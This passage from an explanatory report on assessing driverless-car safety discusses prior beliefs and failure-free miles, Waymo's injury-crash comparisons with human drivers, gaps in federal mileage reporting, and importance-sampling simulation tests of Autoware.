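The last row shows a danger: an assessor who starts at 95% needs no road test at all, so an official should look hardest at where the prior belief came from. A company might point to its development process. Littlewood and Strigini considered that kind of argument and found that someone who starts with no view of a process and sees it succeed eight times out of eight should put the chance of another success at 90%. No company has built eight earlier vehicles and shown each to be a hundred times as safe as human drivers, which would take more than 27 billion failure-free miles for each one.

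The company can claim a smaller safety improvement without adding much to the required distance. If the assessor is 90% sure that the fleet is ten times as safe as human drivers, the distance rises to 76 million failure-free miles. For a fleet twice as safe, it is 137 million. The assessor's confidence matters most, and reaching 90% still takes good evidence, even for a modest goal.

In the same example, a single death raises the required distance from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, whereas under RAND's method it rises from 275 million to 435 million. The assessor also assumes that no car could do better than one death in 10^15 miles, because tyres and engines sometimes fail. After a death, the 90% in the worst prior moves to a car that good. Such a car would almost never kill anyone, so the death looks like strong evidence that the fleet is the bad one. If the assessor could justify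 a floor of one death in 10^12 miles, about 920 million miles would be enough.

This is harsh, and a company could fairly object that nobody believes its cars are that close to perfect. The company can address this by supporting a more detailed prior with evidence before the test. Choosing a prior after a death because it gives a better answer would defeat the purpose of the method.

### What happens when the assumptions fail

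RAND's figure of 275 million miles depends on four assumptions. The 3 / r rule gives the figures below when one assumption fails and the other three hold.

| Assumption | Example of a failure | Effect on the 275 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged conditions | Roads in service are three times as risky for the car as the test roads | 825 million needed |
| Independent failures | Deaths come in groups of six | 1.65 billion needed |
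| Every failure reported | Half of the deaths go unreported | 550 million needed |
| Unchanged software | 100 cars receive a major update every month, and the count restarts each time | The count never passes 1.8 million |

Conditions can change even on the same streets. Companies usually test with a trained operator ready to take over, so a record without deaths is evidence about the car and the operator together.

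Miles are not independent when one cause can affect many of them at once. Suppose a fault kills people only in a kind of ice storm that hits a city about once every two years, and kills six people each time. A fleet that drives 275 million miles a year there has the same average death rate as human drivers. But its chance of a year without a death is 61%, rather than the 5% it would be if the miles were independent, because there may be no storm that year. The tester needs more winters or more cities with separate weather, because extra cars in the same city would meet the same storms.

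Software can fail in clusters. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) describes how a sudden change in driving conditions can lead a car to make several mistakes in a row, and how one error can corrupt a program's internal state and cause more. Doubt about whether test results are independent can also limit what testing achieves. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) calculates how confident a cautious assessor could be after a long failure-free run. Confidence rose with each success at first, but if the assessor had any doubt about independence, it eventually fell towards zero, because a very long run of successes could also mean that the system had stayed in easy conditions.

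Reporting errors affect both the human crash rate and the fleet's. Few road deaths go unrecorded, but drivers often fail to report minor crashes, and RAND puts the true human crash rate at about 382 per 100 million miles, twice the reported figure. A fleet that reports every minor crash will therefore look worse than it is when compared with the reported human rate. Any crashes the fleet fails to record will make it look safer.

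The evidence needed also depends on how much detail the log records about each error. Salako and Muhammad studied a monitor that decides whether the car should intervene, and that can either raise a false alarm or miss a danger. Whether the log recorded the type of error made no difference when there were no errors, but could matter a great deal after one. In one case, an assessor who took account of the type needed about 10 trillion further correct decisions to regain 95% confidence. An assessor who knew only that some error had occurred would have been too optimistic, stopping after about a thousandth as many. An official should therefore ask for the full record of each failure, not only the count.

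### Whether a software update resets the count

Strictly, the count of failure-free miles restarts at zero after any update, because the earlier miles were driven by a different version of the system. Chambers argues that changing one line of code, or one parameter of a neural network, invalidates a safety claim based on past operating hours. He cites a 2019 outage in which one bad firewall rule at the internet company Cloudflare took down a large part of the web. Littlewood and Strigini likewise warned that a repair can introduce a new fault that does unlimited harm, and that the way to gain confidence in a repair is to run the software for a long time afterwards.

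But an assessor who knows that a new version differs only slightly from the old one does know something about it. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much the old miles are worth. In their example, the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough to meet the human benchmark given the 90% prior belief. The distance that the new version must then drive depends on how sure the assessor is that it is no worse:

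- if certain, no further miles;
- if 99% sure, about 19 million miles without a death;
- if 80% sure, about 170 million.

The last figure is higher than the 69 million miles that the old version needed from scratch because the calculation assumes nothing about the new version beyond the assessor's confidence that it is no worse than the old one. If an assessor would be willing to start afresh with the new version at 90%, relying on the old miles saves driving only when the assessor is more than about 95% sure that the update did no harm. Otherwise, it is better to reset the count. The same figures apply when a company moves unchanged cars to a new city.

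So miles driven before an update still count only to the extent that the company can show the update did not make the system less safe. This should be easy to show for a corrected street name on a map, but not for a retrained network that recognises pedestrians. Salako and Muhammad restrict their results to the periods between significant updates or changes of environment. A company may argue that a simple, separate safety system stayed the same and still catches the main system's errors. That helps, but a retrained main system may make different errors, including some that the safety system was not built to catch.

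A company also has to treat its successes and failures alike. After a fatal crash, it may say that it has fixed the fault, so the death should no longer count against its cars. But if the repair changed the cars enough to exclude the death, the miles driven before the crash can't count in full as evidence of safety either.

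## Checking a driverless fleet's crash record against human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. That is close to the 275 million miles without a death that RAND's test requires, and more than enough to compare injuries, which are much more common. On its Safety Impact page, Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes causing a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 82% fewer causing any injury.

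| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval for the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Pedestrian injured | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84% to 97% |

Readers can calculate most of these counts from the percentages and the number of crashes avoided that Waymo publishes. For serious crashes, the 55 avoided are 94.8% of the expected number, so human drivers would have had about 58 and Waymo had 3. The rates for individual cities give the same total, with one serious crash in Phoenix, two in San Francisco and none in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta. Waymo also publishes a downloadable list with the federal report number of every crash it counted, so outsiders can look up each one.

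Three is a small number, and luck could have made it lower or higher. If crashes happen independently and at a steady rate, the number over a fixed distance follows a Poisson distribution. The upper end of the 95% interval is the average, λ, at which a fleet would have three crashes or fewer only 2.5% of the time:

e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2 + λ³/6) = 0.025, which gives λ = 8.8

The lower end is about 0.6, the average at which three or more crashes would happen only 2.5% of the time. Compared with the 58 expected crashes, the two ends give a reduction of between 85% and 99%. Waymo uses a slightly different method that also allows for chance in the human figures, but this makes little difference because human drivers cover so many billions of miles.

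Even the bottom of that range is a large improvement, but it doesn't quite support Waymo's advertising claim, reported in Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot*, that its robotaxis are "more than 10 times safer than the average human driver". For serious crashes, the best estimate is now about 19 times, but the interval extends down to 6.6. For all injury crashes, the figure is 5.6.

### How Waymo counts a crash

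The crash data come from reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator. Waymo counts a crash as an injury crash if anyone involved, inside its car or not, was allegedly hurt, regardless of fault. Ignoring fault is sensible, because otherwise an official would have to rely on the company's opinion of who caused each crash.

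To count serious crashes, Waymo requests police reports and includes crashes in which the police recorded a death or an incapacitating injury. If it can't obtain a report before publication, it lists the crash's severity as unknown. With so few serious crashes, one or two missing reports could change the estimate. If there had been five serious crashes instead of three, the reduction would be 91%, with an interval from 80% to 97%.

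Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car or its car was legally parked. Police data on human drivers leave out such vehicles too, so the comparison is fair. But if a robotaxi stops abruptly and two other cars collide while avoiding it, the robotaxi's crash and injury counts don't go up. They also don't go up when a robotaxi blocks a fire engine.

The human and driverless crash rates must also use the same unit. In 2022, US police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A driverless company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so its rate should be compared with the second figure. Compared with the first, a fleet that crashes as often as human drivers would appear to crash almost twice as often.

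### How the human benchmark is built

A group of academics, developers, insurers and independent researchers has published a list of pitfalls in comparing driverless and human crash records, the RAVE (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation) checklist. In *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues say that two of the checklist's most important requirements are to compare the same kinds of crash and the same kinds of driving. They work for Waymo, whose method follows the checklist, but the advice is sound. An international standard based partly on the checklist is in preparation.

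Waymo starts with police crash records and state mileage data for the counties where it operates. It keeps only passenger vehicles and excludes freeways. It then makes two adjustments that can each change the result considerably.

The first correction allows for crashes that human drivers never report. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes aren't reported to the police, so about 100 happen for every 68 on record. Waymo therefore raises the human injury rate by about 47%. The 32% is a national estimate and may be wrong for these cities. But even if human drivers there reported every injury crash, the expected number would be about 696, and Waymo's 183 would still be 74% fewer, compared with 82% fewer after the correction.

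Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments. Human drivers probably fail to report some of those too, so the benchmark, if anything, makes them look slightly safer than they are.

The second adjustment allows for where the cars drive. Suppose human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving downtown. Their average is three. A robotaxi fleet that does three-quarters of its driving downtown should be compared with a benchmark of five, the rate human drivers would have with the same split of miles. If the fleet had three injury crashes per million miles, its rate would equal the unadjusted human average but be 40% below the adjusted benchmark.

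Scanlon and colleagues report that the appropriate human benchmark for Waymo in San Francisco changed with where its cars drove. In early testing, Waymo drove in areas with a human crash rate below the county average. After it opened a commercial service, it drove more in dense areas, and the benchmark rose to more than 30% above that average. If the benchmark were not adjusted for location, a company could make its record look better by testing on quiet streets and comparing itself with the whole city.

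Waymo can't correct for every difference in driving conditions. Human crash rates are higher late at night, but the mileage data give only an annual average for each place, so Waymo can't match the comparison by time of day. None of the cities in the comparison gets much snow, so the record provides no evidence about driving in snow.

### Injuries by type, and deaths

People who never chose to ride in a driverless car also benefit. Compared with human drivers, the fleet had 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 86% fewer that injured cyclists and 82% fewer that injured motorcyclists. An official who applies Koopman's condition on identifiable groups can find this somewhat reassuring, although the figures cover injuries and not deaths.

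The improvement varies widely by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, compared with the 404 expected of human drivers. It had 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with 169 expected, and these now make up nearly half of its total.

Deaths are harder to judge, and Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of fatal crashes because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant result. Its category of serious injury or worse includes deaths, so at most three of the crashes it counted can have been fatal. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) found no fatal crash in the federal reports for this type of vehicle, from any company, between July 2021 and December 2024.

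Whether the number is zero or three makes a great difference. In 2024 there were 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles on US roads, and at that rate 271.3 million miles would bring about 3.3 deaths. If a fleet were exactly as deadly as human drivers, its chance of doing at least as well as each possible record would be:

- no deaths, 4%;
- one death or none, 16%;
- two or fewer, 37%;
- three or fewer, 59%.

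The fleet would barely meet the usual 95% confidence standard if it had no deaths, and would miss it with even one. A company that planned from the start to allow three deaths would need about 646 million miles to meet the same standard. These figures are rough because a proper benchmark would count vehicles in fatal crashes on the surface streets of Waymo's own cities, but they are close enough to show why nobody should claim a 95% reduction in deaths.

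There are reasons to expect some reduction in deaths. The cars don't get drunk or tired, and they have very few serious crashes of any kind. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But the reduction in deaths is still a prediction that the road record can't yet confirm.

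An expert interviewed by Northeastern Global News (2025) thought Waymo's statistics showed that its cars were no deadlier than human-driven ones, but that it was "a leap to say they're safer than humans". This now looks too cautious about injuries, but it may be slightly generous about deaths, since one to three deaths would not rule out the cars being somewhat deadlier than human drivers.

### Two studies of nearly the same miles

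Waymo's own researchers published the main peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), which covered 56.7 million miles to the end of January 2025. They found statistically significant reductions in crashes with any injury, with a serious injury or death, and with an airbag deployment. The overall reduction in injury crashes was 79%, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026).

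They also divided the crashes into 11 types and found no type in which Waymo was significantly worse. But some types are rare, so a modest increase in one of them could easily go undetected. The evidence is clear for junctions, where the reduction was 96%, with an interval from 87% to 99%.

Kusano and colleagues raised the human figures to include unreported crashes. At the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US car insurers fund, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger instead counted only the driverless crashes that an ordinary person would have reported to the police.

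They began with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024. Many were duplicates or updates, and removing those left 977 separate incidents. They then discarded 239 of these, or 24.5%, for one or more of the following reasons:

- the incident did not happen on a public road (88);
- it was not really a crash, such as a car running over small debris (76);
- a person was driving at the time (107).

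Two more reports had too little detail to use. For the remaining 736, the researchers read the company's account and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police, ignoring the cost of damaged sensors and the company's fame. They answered yes if an airbag had deployed, and usually no if somebody complained of pain but left the scene. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they settled the other cases by discussion.

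Only 22% of the crashes passed this test. Of these, 89 involved Waymo's cars, and 64 of those 89 crashes happened with no human driver. The 64 crashes occurred over about 50 million driverless miles, a rate of 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, Smart Cities Dive reports. Waymo's crash rate was therefore 68% lower, and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

The 68% reduction has an interval of roughly 60% to 76%, which accounts only for chance. The researchers' judgement is a bigger worry, because another team might have classified some crashes differently. But Waymo had 64 reportable crashes and would have had about 203 at the human rate. To erase that difference, the researchers would have had to wrongly dismiss about 139 driverless Waymo crashes, which seems very unlikely.

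The two studies agree closely on injuries, at 79% and 81%, although they treated unreported crashes in opposite ways. This is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on the 32% correction. It is weaker evidence that the underlying data are accurate, because both studies used the same federal crash reports and Waymo's own mileage figures, for mostly the same period. If Waymo had overstated its mileage or failed to report crashes, both results would be wrong in the same direction. NHTSA can investigate missing reports and compares the reports it receives with police and media accounts, but nobody checks the published mileage in the same way.

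The results differ most in San Francisco. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports only 35% fewer reportable crashes there, compared with 76% fewer in Phoenix and 71% fewer in Los Angeles. (In Austin, where Waymo drove few miles, its rate was 4% higher.) Waymo's current figures show 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, its best result in any city.

Part of the gap comes from comparing all reportable crashes with injury crashes. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that differences in which crashes count as reportable may also have distorted the IIHS result. The benchmark is another likely reason, because IIHS compared Waymo with human drivers across the whole urban area, including suburbs, without adjusting for Waymo's concentration in busier districts. If the right benchmark were 30% higher, the 35% reduction would become 50%.

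San Francisco matters because it accounts for more than half of the injury crashes Waymo expects from human drivers across all its cities. An official who distrusts the San Francisco benchmark can leave the city out. Waymo's published rates for the other four cities then imply about 127 injury crashes, compared with 471 expected for human drivers, a reduction of 73%.

### Objections to the comparison

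Waymo's 271.3-million-mile record combines many versions of its software. Waymo says that splitting the record by version would leave too few crashes in each part for reliable statistics, and that most of the miles are recent. Nearly four-fifths of them came after January 2025. The reduction in injury crashes was also slightly larger at 271.3 million miles than at 56.7 million, so there is no sign that updates have made the cars worse on average.

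The next version still needs its own evidence, and Waymo relies on separate tests and a safety case to approve each release. An update can also fail to fix a known problem without affecting crash rates. In November 2026, International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* reported that federal regulators were investigating nearly 2,900 vehicles to see whether a software fix had worked, after robotaxis continued to pass stopped school buses illegally.

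**Empty vehicles.** Robotaxis often drive without passengers, which can artificially lower their injury rate because nobody is inside to be hurt (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Waymo accepts that this explains part of the benefit, but points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car. The airbag data make this a convincing reply. Crashes with an airbag deployment fell by 82%, the same as injury crashes. In single-vehicle crashes, where an empty car would make the most difference, human drivers would have had 54 airbag deployments and Waymo had none.

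Empty driving also adds traffic. At Waymo's current injury-crash rate, its cars would have to drive about 5.6 miles for every human-driven mile they replaced before total injury crashes rose. Driving empty to collect passengers is unlikely to add that much. But trips that passengers would otherwise have taken by train or bus don't replace any human-driven miles, and the per-mile comparison doesn't account for this.

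**Remote staff.** Waymo's cars can ask a person in a remote office for help in unusual situations. The company says that these staff provide information while the car does the driving, and that an outside audit found the programme in line with industry practice. The crash record reflects the cars and the remote staff working together, as they will in public service. For an official, whether that arrangement will stay the same therefore matters far more than whether it counts as full autonomy. If a company doubled its fleet without hiring more remote staff, or moved their work to a slower connection, its earlier record would be weaker evidence about the new service.

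Some companies' staff can also steer a car remotely, which introduces different risks. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, describes a crash report in which Tesla classified a Model Y collision as involving a remote operator. The federal form puts staff who drive remotely and staff who only advise in the same category, so researchers can't tell them apart. IIHS has asked NHTSA to change this.

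Waymo's figures and the IIHS study exclude freeways from both the driverless record and the human benchmark. The comparison is therefore fair for surface streets, but it provides almost no evidence about freeways, where human drivers have 22% of their police-reported crashes, according to the Inquirer. Waymo says it will publish separate freeway figures once it has enough miles. Until then, the record does not support applying the 95% figure to freeway driving, and it is consistent with California's restriction on Waymo's freeway service.

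Streetsblog USA considers the average human driver far too low a standard for judging driverless cars. Waymo replies that it is measuring its cars' effect on today's roads, where some people drive drunk or distracted. It adds that calculating a crash rate for sober drivers would require knowing how many miles they drive, and that there are no good local figures for this.

Researchers have found ways to estimate how a better-than-average driver would perform. Scanlon and colleagues describe a "model driver" benchmark by Goodall, who used studies of everyday driving to estimate how much less often people crash when they are sober, rested, attentive and cautious. In insurance data, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims across 25 million miles than human-driven vehicles in general, and 90% fewer than those from model years 2018 to 2021, which have better safety equipment.

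Waymo's advantage would be smaller if it were compared with good drivers rather than average ones. If good drivers had half as many crashes per mile as average drivers, they would have had 29 serious crashes over Waymo's distance. Waymo's 3 would still be 90% fewer, or at least 70% fewer at the cautious end of the interval. Its reduction in injury crashes would fall from 82% to 64%, and would disappear only against drivers 5.6 times as safe as average. The evidence on deaths is already thin, and it would be weaker still against a stricter benchmark.

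Professional drivers are a more practical comparison group when a city is deciding whether robotaxis should take over work from taxis and ride-hailing cars. Taxi drivers may crash less than average because they are more skilled, or more because they are tired after long shifts. Waymo says no public source gives both crashes and mileage for professional drivers across a wide range of outcomes. A city that licenses taxis could fill this gap more easily than Waymo, because it can require operators to provide both. It would also need to compare the two groups on the same streets at the same hours, or the result would mostly reflect where and when each group works.

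### Fleets that publish no mileage

All of these comparisons depend on knowing how far the cars drove. At the human rate in the IIHS study, drivers would have ten police-reportable crashes in 2.5 million miles. A company that reported ten such crashes would therefore have a poor record if its cars had driven one million miles, but an excellent one if they had driven ten million.

US rules require companies to report crashes but not the miles their vehicles drive. Under NHTSA's Standing General Order, a company must report a crash within five days if its automated system was engaged in the 30 seconds beforehand and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag, led to a vehicle being towed, or involved a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. Less serious crashes go into a monthly report if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000, if the driverless car struck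 something, or if it was the only vehicle involved. These thresholds date from June 2025. Earlier rules covered many trivial contacts that are now exempt, so a fall in a company's reported crashes after that date may reflect the rule change rather than safer driving.

Scanlon and colleagues know of no company except Waymo that has shared both its crashes and detailed mileage. The IIHS researchers found 50 reportable crashes involving Cruise's cars and 10 involving Zoox's, but could not calculate a rate for either company. Tesla also files crash reports, but the rate for its robotaxis can't be calculated either. The public data can't show whether their record is better than Waymo's or worse than the average human driver's. Waymo's results don't help, because Tesla's cars use different software and sensors.

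In April 2026, IIHS (2026) asked NHTSA to require every company to report its monthly mileage by location. It also asked for one clear record per crash and an end to blacking out entire crash descriptions. IIHS reads each account by hand, but that won't work for much longer because NHTSA now expects about 5,400 reports a year on automated driving systems.

NHTSA refused to add mileage to the order's reporting requirements. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (May 2026), the agency describes the order as an early warning of defects and says it was not designed for comparing companies. NHTSA can still ask for mileage when it investigates a particular company. Requesting mileage case by case suits a search for individual defects, but it does little to help an official decide whether a whole fleet is safer than the drivers it would replace.

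Waymo supports broader reporting, and an industry association has proposed a national data repository, but Axios reports that legislation has stalled in Congress. NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, which would give it another chance to include mileage. In the meantime, a state or city that grants permits can make monthly mileage reports a condition of the permit. This requirement may meet some resistance, because NHTSA wants federal rules to replace what it calls an "onerous patchwork" of state requirements. But companies already know how far their cars drive, so the figure should be easy to provide, and if a company refuses, officials have no way to check its claims about crash rates.

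## Estimating rare crashes in simulation

Only cars already on the road have a crash record, and even Waymo's is too short to compare its cars' death rate with that of human drivers. In a simulator, a company can test its software before release without putting anyone at risk. But a safe car rarely crashes in realistic simulated traffic either, so nearly all of the computing goes into simulating uneventful driving.

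Suppose a simulated car has a small probability p of crashing in each run. In n runs, testers should expect about np crashes, and chance will typically move the count up or down by about √(np). The relative error of their estimate of p is therefore about 1/√(np), so an error of 10% requires about 100 crashes. If the car crashes in one run in a million, that takes about 100 million runs. If each run simulates ten seconds of driving in real time, one computer would need about 32 years.

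### Making crashes common, then correcting for it

Importance sampling makes rare events common in a test, then reweights the results to recover their true probability. Suppose another driver cuts in dangerously in one run in 10,000, and the car crashes in 1% of those runs and in no others. Testers alter the simulation so that half of all runs contain a dangerous cut-in. Cut-ins are now 5,000 times as common, so each crash counts as 1/5,000 of a crash. In 20,000 runs, the testers would see about 10,000 cut-ins and 100 crashes, which count as 0.02 crashes after weighting. Dividing by 20,000 gives the true crash rate of one in a million. Without the alteration, testers would need about 100 million runs to see 100 crashes.

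In the general rule, P(x) is again the true probability of situation x, and f(x) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. If q(x) is the probability of that situation in the altered simulation, then

p = Σ P(x) f(x) = Σ q(x) × [P(x) / q(x)] × f(x)

The two sums are equal because q(x) cancels out. The second is an average over the altered simulation in which each failure counts as P(x)/q(x) instead of 1. That ratio is the weight, w(x), and the testers' estimate after n altered runs is

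estimate = (1/n) × Σ w(xᵢ) f(xᵢ)

Suppose the altered simulation produces a crash in 10% of runs, and all the crashes have nearly the same weight. That weight must be about 0.00001, because 10% of it has to equal the crash probability being estimated, one in a million. The only remaining uncertainty is in the 10% crash rate, which testers can measure quickly. The squared relative error is (1 − 0.1)/(0.1 × n), or 9/n, so a relative error of 10% takes 900 runs instead of 100 million.

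If the weights vary, the saving shrinks. When a share s of the altered runs end in a crash, and the standard deviation of the crashes' weights is c times their average, a 10% error takes

n = 100 × ((1 + c²)/s − 1)

When s is 10%, the estimate needs 900 runs if c is 0, 1,900 if c is 1 and 9,900 if c is 3. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) warns that a poor match between the altered distribution and the true one can make the weights highly variable and the estimates inaccurate.

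This is especially a problem in traffic, because a run's weight is the product of the weights of all its altered actions. If a simulator changes 100 actions and each contributes a factor of either 0.9 or 1.1, the product can range from 0.00003 to nearly 14,000. A good simulator therefore leaves most vehicles' actions unchanged most of the time.

### Reaching a rare crash in stages

Subset simulation, also called multilevel splitting, avoids weights by writing a tiny probability as a product of larger ones. Testers might begin with 5,400 ordinary runs and record how close the car came to hitting something. Suppose it came within four metres in 10% of them. The testers restart from those runs, vary what happens next, and collect 5,400 runs that all come within four metres. If 10% of these come within 2.5 metres, they restart from that group, and so on. If the sixth stage is contact, and 10%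 of runs reach each stage from the one before, the probability of a crash is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.000001

The six stages take 32,400 runs. If those runs were independent, the relative error would be 10%, since each stage adds 9/5,400 to the squared relative error. The actual error would be somewhat larger because runs that start from the same near miss resemble one another.

He and colleagues list this method among the ways to make safety estimates practical. It doesn't require guessing which events to exaggerate, but it does require a measure that changes steadily as a crash approaches. Distance works for a car that brakes slightly too late, but it works badly for one that drives normally until a software fault makes it stop suddenly in a roundabout, because earlier near misses don't indicate that the fault is coming.

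### Training the surrounding traffic

A trip through a city has thousands of variables, compared with only a few in a short cut-in, so testers can't work out by hand which to alter. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained the other simulated vehicles to make that choice through reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The reward was higher when the weighted crash estimate varied less, so the vehicles learned when a dangerous manoeuvre would be most informative.

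Ordinary reinforcement learning worked poorly even on the simpler task of causing as many crashes as possible, because almost every moment of driving is safe and the software learns nothing about crashes from those moments. Feng's team deleted them from the training data, which removed 99.3% of the time steps in that task, and the training then worked.

The basic experiment simulated a car on 400 metres of two-lane highway. The car crashed in about 0.16 of every million runs in natural traffic and in 3,210 of every million in the trained traffic. Estimating the natural crash rate to within 30%, at 90% confidence, required 190 million runs in natural traffic but about 91,000 in the trained traffic. Crashes were about 20,000 times as common, but the number of runs needed fell only about 2,100-fold because the crashes carried unequal weights. With equal weights, about 9,400 runs would have been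 enough.

The researchers checked the weighted results against 234 million plain runs, and the two agreed. At the natural crash rate, those runs would contain only about 37 crashes, which is enough to reveal an overall error of a third or more but too few to check each type of crash with much precision.

The researchers also put a real car running Autoware, an open-source driving program, on two test tracks and surrounded it with virtual traffic. The estimates reached the same 30% precision after 156 runs on one track and 117 on the other, compared with more than 20 million runs on either track for plain testing.

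### The Michigan assessment of Autoware

Several of the same researchers have since built the method into a test that an outside body could apply to any company's car. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the test, which treats the driving software as a black box and has two parts. The first is a competency test, modelled on the human driving test, that checks whether the car can handle specified situations. The second, called the Driving Intelligence Test, uses importance sampling to estimate a crash rate in continuous traffic.

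In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied both to Autoware in a simulated copy of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track. The operational design domain was city streets with a 30 mph limit, in daylight and dry weather.

The competency test covered 14 situations, which represent the kinds of crash that made up 63.3% of those reported in the surrounding county in 2021. For cut-ins, the researchers took 11,701 real examples from a public dataset and described each by the gap between the vehicles and their difference in speed. They then graded possible cases by how hard the car would have to brake, compared with how hard human drivers braked. They dropped the trivial and physically impossible cases and sampled the rest, taking more of the dangerous ones. Autoware drove each of the 783 cases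 across the 14 situations three times, and failed a situation if it had a single collision in it.

Autoware passed six of the 14 tests. It could follow another car, obey a traffic light, get past a stopped vehicle partly blocking its lane, and respond to a cut-in, a neighbouring vehicle drifting over, and a pedestrian on a crosswalk. It failed the other eight by very different margins.

| Situation failed | Runs that ended in a collision |
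|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses away from a crosswalk | 79% |
| Oncoming vehicle drifts into the car's lane | 71% |
| Another vehicle turns left across the car's path | 56% |
| Another vehicle merges into a roundabout | 46% |
| Car turns right | 32% |
| Car merges into a roundabout | 7% |
| Another vehicle turns right into the car's path | 3% |
| Car turns left across oncoming traffic | 3% |

The score of six out of 14 is less stable than it looks. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, also reported six passes for Autoware, but only four were the same. Autoware failed the cut-in and the drifting neighbour, which it later passed, and passed the left turn and the merge into a roundabout, which it later failed. The number of left-turn cases rose from 53 to 91 between the versions,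 so the larger sample may have caught crashes that the smaller one missed.

A pass also depends on the assumption that a car which passes one case would pass all the similar cases around it. The researchers aim for 95% confidence, and they use this assumption to calculate it. Software that fails abruptly, at one particular distance and speed, would break the assumption.

To estimate the crash rate, the simulator ran Autoware for about 3,500 laps of a route with junctions and roundabouts. At each moment, it multiplied the natural probability of each manoeuvre a nearby vehicle might make by the chance that the manoeuvre would cause a crash. It used the results to identify the most threatening vehicle and made that vehicle's dangerous manoeuvres more likely. The other vehicles behaved normally, which limited the variation in the weights used to correct for the change.

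In simulation, Autoware crashed 3.01 times per thousand miles. The researchers put the human rate at 3.00 per million miles, so Autoware crashed about 1,000 times as often. Some of its faults would be hard to find with test cases written in advance. When another vehicle edged into a small roundabout at a particular position, Autoware tried to plan a new path and got stuck. Its developers fixed this after the researchers reported it. Autoware also did not yield when it had the right of way, even to drivers who clearly weren't going to stop. At one junction, it stopped in the middle of a left turn for a car facing a red light.

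Continuous traffic also shows what happens after the car has avoided the first danger. *TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the simulator, describes a run in which a vehicle cut in front of a car running Autoware. The car braked to a halt, pulled away very slowly, and was still crawling when the vehicle behind ran into it. It would have passed a competency test, because such a test ends once the original collision is no longer possible.

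Autoware's result is convincing evidence that it wasn't ready for public roads, though nobody had claimed it was. It is much weaker evidence that the method can certify a safe car. At three crashes per thousand miles, plain simulation would produce 100 crashes in about 33,000 miles, so importance sampling was hardly necessary. For a car as safe as a human driver, plain simulation would need about 33 million miles to produce as many crashes, and the method needs to be shown to work at that crash rate.

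### When the altered simulation misses a kind of crash

Suppose a car has a one-in-a-million chance of crashing in each run, half from cut-ins and half from stopped lorries that it fails to recognise. The testers know about cut-ins and make them common, but leave the lorries at their natural frequency. In 900 runs they see about 90 cut-in crashes and report 0.5 crashes per million runs, with a relative error of 10%. Their 95% interval, from 0.4 to 0.6, excludes the true rate of 1 per million.

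More runs of the same kind would narrow the interval around the wrong answer. The chance of seeing even one lorry crash in 900 runs is about 1 in 2,200. If one did occur, it would count as a full crash, and the estimate would jump to more than 1,000 times the true value. The method is statistically unbiased because, averaged over endless repetitions of the test, the rare huge overestimates balance the usual underestimates. But an official sees the result of only one test, which will usually be an underestimate.

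Feng and colleagues state that this long-run guarantee holds only if q(x) is above zero for every situation in which a crash is possible. If the simulator contains no stopped lorries, no number of runs will correct the estimate.

Researchers have run into this problem repeatedly. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) tests methods on a mathematical problem with three separate failure regions. A standard method, which adjusts the distribution it samples from as it runs, missed the third region and gave a clearly biased estimate. A distribution that put more samples in unlikely areas had a better chance of finding that region.

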